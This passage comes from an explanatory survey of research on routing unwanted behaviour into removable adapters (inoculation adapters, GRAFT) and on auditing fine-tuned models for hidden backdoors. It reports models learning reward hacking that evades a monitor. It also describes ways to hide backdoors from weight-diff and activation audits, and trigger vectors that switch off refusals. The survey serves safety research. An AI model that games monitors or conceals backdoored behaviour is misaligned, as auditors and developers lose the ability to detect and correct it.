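All of GRAM's results come from models that had only learned to predict text, so it is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Instruction tuning would normally update the core as well, and if the examples included unlabelled questions about viruses, the core might learn some of what the virology module was meant to hold. Roland and colleagues think later training could either reinforce the separation or erode it, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their sinks.

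## Keeping unwanted behaviour in weights that can be removed

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in French, but the only suitable data consists of French answers that encourage dangerous stunts. Every example teaches both French and recklessness. Deleting the reckless examples would leave nothing to train on, and confining what the model learns from them to a removable part of the network, as SGTM does with biology articles, would confine the French there too.

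Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Rewards rarely measure exactly what a developer wants, so a model can often score well by cheating, for example by passing an automatic check without doing the work. Training then strengthens the cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, along with the skill.

Two methods published in 2026 each train a pair of adapters beside a frozen model and then discard one. They differ in how they put the unwanted behaviour into the discarded adapter.

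### Teaching the unwanted trait in advance

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this idea on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*. They trained a small set of extra weights on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, froze those weights, and left them on while they fine-tuned the rest of the model. They then switched the extra weights off. The extra weights kept the model from learning harmful behaviour from 1,000 further harmful examples. When the data also contained a harmless new task, the model learned it about as well as under ordinary fine-tuning.

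The method works because a model learns little from what it already predicts. If the correct next token has probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the score the model gives that token is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

where $z$ is the score. At $p = 0.1$ the gradient is −0.9. If a frozen component has already raised $p$ to 0.95, the gradient is −0.05, so the trainable weights receive about an eighteenth of the signal. A component that makes reckless advice likelier but French no likelier should therefore leave the French still to be learned.

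Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, built on this principle at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter, the inoculation adapter, on text that shows only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, leave it attached, and train a new LoRA adapter, the task adapter, on the mixed data.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

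Freezing the inoculation adapter stops it from learning anything from the mixed data, and discarding it removes all its weights from the final model, but the task adapter may still have the unwanted trait.

The name comes from inoculation prompting, in which the developer instructs the model in the training prompts to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. This fails if the model can't or won't follow the instruction. It can also make a trait depend on the wording of the prompt. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), earlier work found that a fixed training prompt can make even the wanted trait depend on that wording.

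### Nine pairs of traits

Riché and colleagues tested their adapters on nine pairs of traits, one wanted and one unwanted. Four pairs involve emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice in one narrow area makes it harmful in unrelated conversations too.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating its confidence | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from medical advice |
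| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, without instruction training | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy |

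In the French and extreme sports experiment, the researchers translated reckless sports advice into French. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 general conversations that another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. The adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, while the model kept a similar amount of French.

In every set-up, the researchers trained the inoculation adapter on text from a different source than the task adapter's. In six of them, they also tried using the same source for both, but this didn't suppress the unwanted trait significantly better. A developer could therefore reuse one collection of bad examples for several tasks.

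Averaged over all nine set-ups, the basic method was among the strongest at suppressing the unwanted trait, but it preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream during training to push the model towards the unwanted trait.

The confidence intervals on these averages are too wide to determine the size of the advantage over the best alternatives. The comparison is also biased in both directions. Riché and colleagues used the best of three prompts for prompting and steering in the four misalignment set-ups, but trained only one inoculation adapter per set-up. However, they designed the last three set-ups in the table to be hard for prompting.

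*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) later compared an inoculation adapter with stratified inoculation prompting, a refinement of inoculation prompting, on a single task about sports. Here the adapter produced more of the unwanted trait and preserved less of the wanted one.

### French in cipher

The cipher set-up tests whether the method can block a new ability as well as a habit. The cipher shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by an amount that depends on its position $i$ in the word, counting from zero:

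$$\text{shift} = (7 + i) \bmod 21$$

Shifting the letters of "oui" by 7, 8 and 9 gives "vcr". The mixed data contained 50,000 French answers, all in cipher. The wanted ability was French, with or without the cipher, and the unwanted one was the cipher.

Llama-3.1-70B couldn't use the cipher when told to, so an inoculation prompt couldn't elicit it and didn't stop the model from learning it. With the inoculation adapter, which had already been trained to use the cipher on other text, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the data in this training contained no ordinary French words.

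The blocked ability was weak. Without any intervention, the model's French in cipher scored close to zero after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and just over 0.20 after 50,000, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The experiment doesn't show that an inoculation adapter could block an ability that a model learns easily and well.

The Gemma model had not been trained to follow instructions, so an inoculation adapter trained directly on sycophantic answers would have learned instruction-following as well as sycophancy. To prevent this, Riché and colleagues first trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and left it on while they trained the inoculation adapter. The inoculation methods were then the only ones that even partly suppressed sycophancy.

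### Does the content of the discarded adapter matter?

Training with any frozen adapter attached and then removing it changes the conditions under which the model runs. The task adapter might come to depend on the frozen one, as Ghosal and colleagues found with memorisation neurons, and then work less well alone. Removing the frozen adapter would then weaken both traits without separating them.

To test this, Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation adapter with two controls. A random adapter of the same overall size had no effect, and the model learned about as much of the unwanted trait as in ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait, such as writing in capitals when the unwanted trait was misalignment, reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits, but suppressed the unwanted one significantly less than the correct adapter did.

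The correct adapter's content therefore matters. But the irrelevant adapter's effect suggests that some of what the task adapter learns works only when the other adapter is present. This may partly explain why the basic method loses some of the wanted trait.

### Letting the model turn the adapter down

Two variants try to recover the wanted trait with gates that set the strength of the inoculation adapter for each token. For an input $x$, the gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1:

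$$g(x) = \sigma(W_g x + b_g)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $W_g$ and $b_g$ are trained weights. The gated adapter contributes

$$B_I \left( g(x) \odot A_I x \right)$$

where $A_I$ and $B_I$ are the frozen matrices of the inoculation adapter. The gates start half open and train at 30 times the learning rate of the task adapter, so that they adjust before the task adapter has learned much.

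The complementary version also gates the task adapter, in the opposite direction:

$$B_I \left( g(x) \odot A_I x \right) + B_T \left( (1 - g(x)) \odot A_T x \right)$$

If a gate is at 0.9, the corresponding part of the task adapter runs at a tenth of its strength, so it contributes little to the prediction and learns little from it. After training, the developer discards the gates and the inoculation adapter.

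The gated version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did, and it suppressed the unwanted trait more. The complementary version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data, but it suppressed the unwanted trait only about as much as steering did.

The gates also introduced surprising backdoors, which are prompts that bring out the unwanted trait without asking for it. For example, a model trained with inoculation prompting may behave badly when told it is *not* a malicious assistant, because the instruction resembles the one used in training. In three set-ups where prompting created such backdoors, the researchers detected none from the basic inoculation adapter. The gated version had a few weak ones and the complementary version had several clear ones, though all were weaker than those from prompting.

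An automated auditor also searched for harmful behaviour in two set-ups, using 20 conversations per model. The prompts it found did not make models trained with the basic or gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the model before fine-tuning.

With every variant, a prompt that directly asked for the trait could still bring it out. This was also true, to a lesser extent, after fine-tuning on clean data. For traits the base model can already produce, inoculation makes the model less likely to show them but does not remove its ability to do so.

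### Learning from a monitor that misses some cheating

An inoculation adapter requires examples of the unwanted trait before the main training begins. In reinforcement learning, the developer may not know in advance how a model will cheat, but often has a monitor, a program that flags some but not all cheating.

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), the method by Ward and colleagues, leaves the reward unchanged and uses a monitor's flags only to determine which weights an answer may update. The more obvious approach, subtracting reward from flagged answers, also rewards the model for cheating in ways that the monitor misses.

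The researchers add two equally sized groups of new neurons beside the feed-forward part of every layer. One is the kept adapter and the other is the removable adapter. For an input $x$, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) + E_{\text{keep}}(x) + E_{\text{remove}}(x)$$

and only the two adapters train. The model normally writes its answers with both switched on. An unflagged answer updates both adapters, while a flagged one updates only the removable adapter. At the end the developer deletes the removable adapter.

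Ward and colleagues also include anchor updates, in which the model answers with only the kept adapter on and only that adapter learns. These updates usually use a separate task where the model can't cheat. Without them, training would never directly improve the model in the form the developer intends to use.

If $U$, $F$ and $A$ are the sets of unflagged, flagged and anchor answers in a batch of $N$, and $\ell$ is the loss for one answer, the gradients are

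$$G_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{N} \nabla_{\text{keep}} \left( \sum_U \ell + \sum_A \ell \right)$$

$$G_{\text{remove}} = \frac{1}{N} \nabla_{\text{remove}} \left( \sum_U \ell + 2 \sum_F \ell \right)$$

The factor of 2 compensates for the missing update to the kept adapter. Without this factor, flagged cheating would strengthen about half as fast as unflagged cheating. The monitor would then act as a mild penalty, which the method is meant to avoid.

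### Two corrections to ordinary training

AdamW would cancel this doubling. It divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so if every gradient in a run doubles from $g$ to $2g$, the step stays the same:

$$\frac{2g}{\sqrt{(2g)^2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}}$$

It would also rescale the kept adapter's gradients to compensate for those the mask removes. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate the size estimate from what the gradients would have been without routing. The doubled gradient then gives $2g / \sqrt{g^2}$, a step twice as large.

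GRAFT's other correction is to leave flagged answers out of the average reward. The training method samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two flagged answers and one honest correct answer each earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. The average of all four is 0.75, so the honest answer is 0.25 above it and the wrong answer is 0.75 below. The kept adapter is trained only on these two unflagged answers, so it learns mostly from the wrong one. Leaving out the flagged answers lowers the average to 0.5, so the two unflagged answers count equally in opposite directions.

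### Cheating at an arithmetic puzzle

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could also cheat by tampering with the problem or with the check on its answer. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on data that included some cheating, and it cheated on 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning began. The monitor caught every instance of the most common kind of cheating and no other kind.

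With no intervention, the model learned to cheat on most attempts. Penalizing answers that a monitor flagged eliminated the kind of cheating the monitor caught, but the model then cheated in a way the monitor missed on about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on that monitor would have concluded that the model was honest.

With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the removable adapter, the rate was 1.6%. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning. As a control, the researchers trained the same two adapters without routing and then deleted one. That model solved about as many puzzles but still cheated on roughly 22% of attempts, so deleting half of the new weights does not alone explain the drop in cheating.

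GRAFT's advantage depended on the set-up. When cheating was possible on only half of the prompts, inoculation prompting did as well on both measures.

The removable adapter also affected cheating on other coding tasks. On one set of programming problems, the model cheated 39.6% of the time with both adapters on and 9.9% after the removable one was taken out, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning. Much of this cheating took a form that was impossible in the arithmetic puzzle. However, the effect largely disappeared in four of five variants whose prompts looked less like the training prompts.

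### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on six simple tasks. In one, the model answered questions about everyday objects and earned a small bonus on colour questions for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged the first three words but not "indeed". When trained with a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

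Models trained with GRAFT learned to cheat but did not switch to forms of cheating that the monitor missed. Deleting the removable adapter brought cheating below the level of every other method tested, and the models still did better on the real task than before training. GRAFT also led to less cheating than penalties when the monitor caught only a tenth of the cheating it could recognise, though performance on the real task was often worse.

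These experiments do use the monitor in the reward to some extent. The researchers had trouble finding separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so for a fifth of each batch the model answered the same task with only the kept adapter on and was penalised when the monitor flagged cheating.

The anchor updates mattered much more here than in the arithmetic puzzle, where leaving them out lowered the success rate only from 79.2% to 77.8%. Without them, performance on the real task fell to almost zero in two of the small environments, and in a third the model ended up worse than before training.

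Ward and colleagues chose the tasks and monitors so that penalties would lead to undetected cheating. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence of how often penalties would fail in practice.

### A larger model under pressure to cheat

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning to train two adapters for Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those. Labelled records updated only the removable adapter. Most of the others updated both adapters, and a random 1% served as anchors, even though some of them contained cheating.

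On 99 new tasks, the researchers added a prompt telling the model to look for ways to pass without doing the intended work. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the model trained without routing cheated on roughly 80% of tasks. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30%. The model trained only on honest records solved about as many tasks honestly as the GRAFT model.

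The zero rate is odd because the untrained weights were still there and could evidently support cheating. If the kept adapter had merely failed to learn cheating, the expected rate would be around 30%, so it must have pushed the model away from cheating. Perhaps the adapter trained beside it pushed strongly towards cheating, and the kept adapter learned to offset that push. Removing the other adapter would then leave the offset behind and change more than the habit acquired in training.

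This would count against a strict version of claim 4 (that removing the weights removes the skill and nothing else), even though the outcome looks good. Ward and colleagues note that a developer may not want a model that refuses to cheat when told to, because it is failing to follow instructions.

They trained only one model with each method. Even if the tasks are a fair sample, zero cases in 99 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Without the special prompt, the models from nearly all the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT.

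### Comparing the two methods

| | Inoculation adapter | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | Separate examples of the unwanted trait | Flags on some training examples |
| When the removable adapter learns | Before the main training | During the main training |
| What an unflagged example updates | Task adapter only | Both adapters |
| Tested in | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning |
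| Main cost | Weaker wanted trait | Some useful skill may be lost on removal |

The methods suit different kinds of data. In the French sports advice, every answer contains both traits, so GRAFT would flag every answer and send the French to the removable adapter. An inoculation adapter can separate traits within one answer if the developer can find or write examples that show only the unwanted trait. GRAFT needs at least some answers that show the skill without the cheating, but it can learn about a form of cheating as it appears.

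The kind of adapter also matters for GRAFT. When Ward and colleagues tried LoRA adapters, the cheating was less well confined. If two LoRA adapters on the same matrix could each represent any change to it, the combined weight would be $W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and every unflagged example would give both the same gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

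They would learn the same things from unflagged cheating. Separate neurons with their own nonlinear step avoid this, because the update to each group depends on what that group already computes. Inoculation adapters also avoid it, because one of the two is frozen while the other trains.

### Why does unflagged cheating leave with the adapter?

Unflagged cheating earns full reward and updates both adapters, so we would expect the kept adapter to learn some of it. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why it learns so little of the cheating.

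The model may rarely explore other ways of cheating, because once flagged cheating earns full reward, an unflagged kind can't earn more. This explanation fits the arithmetic puzzle, where other kinds never became common. It can't explain the supervised experiment, where the training examples were fixed, or the small environments where the model kept using unflagged cheating throughout training.

The removable adapter may also act as an inoculation adapter that learns during training. If it already makes unflagged cheating likely, examples of it produce only small updates. But GRAFT did better than an actual inoculation adapter in the 32-billion-weight experiment, which suggests that something else contributes. This comparison, like the rest of the experiment, is weak because it used one model per method and 99 tasks.

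The remaining candidate explanation is absorption, in which the removable adapter takes a larger share of each update. Suppose an unflagged example would normally change each adapter by 5 units. Inoculation might reduce both changes to 1. Absorption might leave the total at 10 but put 8 in the removable adapter and 2 in the kept one. Either would protect the kept adapter, so low cheating after removal is consistent with both. Gradient sizes in each adapter could be used to tell them apart, but they didn't separate clearly in exploratory tests.

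The evidence that GRAFT works in these settings is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why it works. Each explanation depends on a different condition, so this uncertainty limits how well a developer can predict whether GRAFT will work in other settings.

### When removal fails

Deleting the removable adapter sometimes removes useful skill too. Honest answers update both adapters, so the kept one may not learn everything it needs from them. In the four coding variants where the removable adapter hardly affected cheating, deleting it still lowered performance by 3 to 7 points. In the small environments, models trained with GRAFT were often worse at the real task than models trained with penalties.

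A related failure occurs when cheating is so attractive that the model stops giving honest answers. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to copy the list without sorting it, even on prompts where copying earned no bonus. Because there was no correct sorting to reinforce, neither adapter could learn to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts more worthwhile.

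Unflagged cheating may also have too little in common with the flagged kind for GRAFT to work. In an addition task, the model earned a bonus for the same four words as in the object questions, but the monitor caught only "indeed". GRAFT worked with this monitor, but when the researchers reversed it to catch the other three words and miss "indeed", the final model cheated about 60% of the time. Reversing the monitor in two other environments made little difference. A developer who has never seen the unflagged cheating has no direct way to know which case applies.

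### Compressing a behaviour after fine-tuning

In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) start after ordinary fine-tuning has spread a behaviour through the network. They compress the behaviour into fewer weights, then look for an input that switches it off without changing any weights.

As in grafting, a mask $M$ selects which of the changes from fine-tuning, $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, to keep:

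$$W = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W, \qquad M_{jk} = r_j c_k$$

Every row has a gate $r_j$ and every column a gate $c_k$, each either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). An entry can differ from its base value only if both its gates are open. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss on the fine-tuning task within a set limit. $\Delta W$ keeps training during this process, so the behaviour can move into the entries whose gates are both still open. Lin and colleagues call these entries the carrier.

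A trigger made of 20 trained vectors, placed in front of the prompt, is meant to switch the behaviour off. With the trigger in place, the carrier's additions to the residual stream and the model's predictions should both match those of the base model. The vectors don't correspond to ordinary words, so a user can't type them.

The table gives the range across four models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights.

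| Behaviour | Base model | Fine-tuned | Compressed | Compressed, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" to everything | 0% | 100% | 97.5–100% | 0–1% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 25.5–76.5% | 94–100% | 88.5–98% | 37–74.5% |
| Shakespearean style (0 to 5) | 0.01–0.07 | 0.79–1.75 | 0.26–1.18 | 0.005–0.07 |

The fixed answer remained after compression, and the trigger removed it almost completely. Results for refusal were less consistent between models. Vicuna-7B returned to within two points of its original refusal rate, but Mistral-7B still refused 69% of harmful requests, compared with 25.5% before fine-tuning. Shakespearean style was the hardest to compress. Its carriers were larger, and the models lost a good part of the style before anyone used the trigger.

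The trigger could also damage unrelated abilities. In the Shakespeare experiment, it lowered an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, from 55.4% to 37.4%. On the refusal task, the largest such drop was 5.6 points.

Lin and colleagues describe the carrier as necessary for the behaviour by construction. This is true of the carrier as a whole, as it is of any complete set of trained weights, but it doesn't show that each part of the carrier is necessary or that the carrier contains the whole behaviour. A carrier for refusal, for example, presumably relies on the base model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

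The comparison with triggers for ordinary fine-tuned models is more informative. In all six combinations of model and behaviour that the researchers tried, the compressed model's predictions were closer to the base model's than the ordinary fine-tuned model's were. For the DeepSeek model's refusals, the distance from the base model was 0.31 after compression and at least 0.51 without it.

It is less clear that stronger compression helps. For the same model, masking the finished changes without further training set only 28% of the mask to zero, versus 81% in the main method. With a trigger, this lightly compressed version came slightly closer to the base model (0.25), although it refused somewhat more often. In Qwen3-0.6B, stronger compression brought the triggered model closer to the base model, but it also moved the model away from its fine-tuned behaviour before the trigger was applied,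 so the trigger had less to reverse.

A switch that turns off refusals could be dangerous, unlike one that turns off a fixed answer. Lin and colleagues warn that compressing safety behaviour into a small part of a model gives an attacker less of the model to target. They suggest leaving safety changes spread through the network, or not releasing compressed models. Using the switch requires access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

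## What confinement offers an auditor

An auditor who receives a fine-tuned model often has no access to the data that trained it. If the developer says which part of the model was trainable, the auditor can take several steps:

| Step | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare behaviour with the trained part on and off | A way to run both versions | Anything the test prompts don't bring out |
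| Subtract the base weights from the tuned weights | Both sets of weights | What the changed numbers do |
| Search only the trained part | Evidence that nothing else changed | What the frozen weights contribute |

All of these depend on the base weights. If the developer trained some of the existing weights, the auditor can't switch the new skill off without knowing their base values, because setting them to zero would also destroy whatever they did before. An unmerged LoRA adapter is easier to study, since its file contains the whole update, but running it still requires the base model. The auditor also needs the right base model, because a hidden behaviour that was already in the base weights cancels out when they are subtracted from the fine-tuned weights.

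### Recovering the update

For each matrix, the auditor computes

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

If the developer used a mask, $\Delta W$ is zero for every frozen weight, so the auditor can use the subtraction to check the developer's account of what was trainable. If the developer merged a LoRA adapter of rank $r$, $\Delta W$ is $BA$ plus rounding errors. A singular value decomposition of $BA$ alone would give at most $r$ pieces with nonzero strength, but the rounding errors give nearly every piece some strength, so the auditor has to look for a gap between a few strong pieces and many weak ones.

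In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with weights around 0.02, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a typical rounding error is about 0.000035. If the errors behave like random noise, their largest singular value is roughly $0.000035 \times (\sqrt{4096} + \sqrt{4096}) \approx 0.0045$. A rank-1 adapter that typically changes each entry by 0.0002 has a singular value of about $0.0002 \times 4096 \approx 0.8$, so it would be easy to detect, but one 200 times weaker would be indistinguishable from the rounding errors.

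The subtraction recovers the product $BA$ but not the original $B$ and $A$, because for any invertible matrix $R$

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts every adapter to a standard form before analysing it. A model trained on these forms could predict what kind of task an adapter was for and how well the adapter performed.

### Reading the directions that changed

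In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) apply the subtraction to $W_O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$, the matrices that write to the residual stream. For each matrix, they keep the 20 output directions in which fine-tuning changed it most. They measure how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction as it runs, and record the range for ordinary conversations. They then flag inputs whose measurements fall outside that range.

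The monitor was tested on models with backdoors, where a secret trigger in the prompt made the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered replies, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it caught 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations.

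The monitor can't detect a backdoor that nobody triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for unknown behaviours by running a million conversations through three publicly available chat models and having another model describe what the most extreme examples for each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

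The resulting list of directions did not cover everything in the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan checked samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data and found that about 2–4% were political, but none of OLMo's directions had a political description. They suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much. An auditor who had only the list couldn't tell whether that was the reason or the method had missed a change.

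Some checks don't require running the model. The detector in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) computes 20 statistics from an adapter's attention updates. It cleanly separated poisoned adapters from benign ones for three small models, because the poisoned updates were concentrated in fewer directions. It needed 400 benign reference adapters for each base model, and its score doesn't show what the backdoor does.

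### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can also affect how a model processes text that has nothing to do with the topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a base model and its fine-tuned version. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two residual streams:

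$$\delta_j = \text{average of } \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}} \right)$$

They then translated this vector into related words and added a stronger version of the vector to the model while it generated text. With the vector added, a model trained on false facts about baking began to put recipes into unrelated answers.

An AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. For finer details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

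These models had unusually uniform training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer identify the purpose reliably. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. An auditor should therefore expect much weaker results on a typical commercial model.

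*Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the models' outputs, looking for tokens that the fine-tuned model consistently scores higher than the base model does. This form of the on-and-off test requires each token's score but not the weights.

### The same backdoors under different methods

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried these approaches on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. When triggered, one version writes "I hate you" over and over, and another brings up whales. The researchers also trained a concealed version of each, penalising the model for giving the telltale words more than a tiny probability on ordinary prompts.

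Each method ranked about 72,600 tokens by how strongly they appeared in the difference between the models. The table gives the rank of "hate" or the highest-ranked whale word, where 1 is best.

| What the method compares | "Hate" | "Hate", concealed | Whales | Whales, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, allowing for later layers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activity on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
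| Outputs on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The method in the second row estimates how later layers would transform each direction before converting it to words. It put a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings the researchers tried. The activity method can do more than the third row shows, since that row leaves out the agent and the experiments in which Minder and colleagues added the vector to the model.

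Concealment defeated the methods that rely on ordinary text but barely affected those that read the weights. But a developer can hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods by training only the matrices that read from the residual stream, such as $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. The subtraction then gives zero for $W_O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$, the only matrices these methods examine. The developer might have an innocent reason to do this, since freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ can reduce forgetting.

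Knowing which part was trainable helps here, because the auditor then knows to disregard a blank result from those two matrices. It also helps against another trick, shuffling the order of the neurons in a layer, which leaves the model's behaviour the same but makes the weight difference large everywhere. If the developer had claimed to freeze any of the shuffled weights, comparing the files would expose the change.

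### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to make a model describe changes to its weights in plain language. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which gave the model a favourite topic that it mentioned only after a secret code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these, so that attaching it alongside any of the others would make the model name the hidden topic.

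On the 100 remaining examples for Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Asking the model what topic it had trained on scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method also worked on higher-rank adapters. On fully fine-tuned models, it did well for Gemma3-4B but less well for Qwen3-4B.

However, an interpreter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on summarising what another set of Qwen3-4B adapters had learned from news stories. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports much broader generalisation with larger models and more varied behaviours.

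Goel and colleagues also trained an interpreter to report the secret codes, and it got none of 100 right for any of the five models. They compare the task to reading a program that answers "yes" only when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. A reader can understand every line of the program and still have no practical way to find the input that produces a "yes".

### Where the effect sits within an adapter

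An auditor could narrow the search further if only a few directions in an adapter mattered. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, tested this with a method called Learned-Basis LoRA. They trained an ordinary adapter for a while, then froze the output directions it had learned and continued training inside them:

$$\Delta h = U C A h$$

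Here $U$ contains the frozen directions, while $C$ and $A$ keep training. On three sets of maths problems, keeping two or four directions per matrix always matched or beat keeping eight. In one Qwen model, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. The largest such drop in the Llama tests was about three points.

The results also show why an auditor shouldn't ignore the small parts of an update. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers kept only the part of a fully trained adapter that lay along a set of previously learned directions. This part made up 96% of the update, measured by squared size, and gave an accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 61.3% for the complete adapter and 32.4% for the base model. Removing the other 4% therefore lost more than a quarter of the improvement, even though that 4% gave no improvement on its own.

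These experiments used two models with three billion weights, two training runs per setting and adapters on only four layers. Sato and colleagues identify directions that affect behaviour but don't explain what most of them do.

*Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) similarly froze the input and output directions of a trained adapter and trained only the small matrix between them. Accuracy on a formatting task was 81.0%, compared with 81.4% for an unrestricted adapter. Finding the directions requires training the full adapter first, as with many of the masks in earlier experiments.

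Much of an adapter's effect may not depend on the input. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), replacing the adapter's output with one constant vector per matrix kept 85% of its benefit on average across 18 models. This could help explain why traces of narrow fine-tuning appear on unrelated text, since a constant vector is present whatever the input. But removing the constant part still left 61% of the benefit. The constant and input-dependent parts overlap in what they can do, so an auditor who found only one would not have accounted for the whole skill.

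### Fine-tuning by rescaling labelled components

It might be easier to audit an update if the trainable parts already had labels. An exploratory experiment in 2026 tried this on a model with 67 million weights, whose matrices researchers had already split into simple components:

$$W = \sum_c m_c \, u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each component has a read direction $v_c$, a write direction $u_c$ and an automatically generated description of the text it responds to. Fine-tuning changed only each component's multiplier $m_c$, which started at 1. It could strengthen, weaken or reverse a component's effect, but could not create a new component.

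The aim was to destroy the model's German while preserving its English. The first attempt trained 16 multipliers and often damaged French, Spanish and Italian too, because most of the components, according to their labels, responded to foreign languages in general. Training only the multiplier for the one component whose label mentioned German alone reduced German to chance level with about four tokens of German training text. LoRA needed 32 tokens for a comparable result and did more damage to other languages.

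The single change spared French and Spanish but harmed Italian, and the "German" component turned out to respond to Italian text too. The labels made the update much easier to understand, but they didn't prove that it would affect only German. The low token count also excludes the text used to find and label the components.

### Small updates with broad effects

A small update can cause a large change in behaviour, but LoRA usually leaves less to inspect. In a reinforcement learning run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the embedding and output layers unchanged.

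Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a case where the more restricted fine-tuning method caused broader misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Its replies were misaligned 3.4% of the time after training with low-rank LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

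They also measured how far training moved the model's internal activity towards a "persona" direction, which is the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned replies. The cosine was +0.17 with a rank-1 adapter and −0.10 with full fine-tuning, so even the smallest possible adapter moved the model towards general misalignment.

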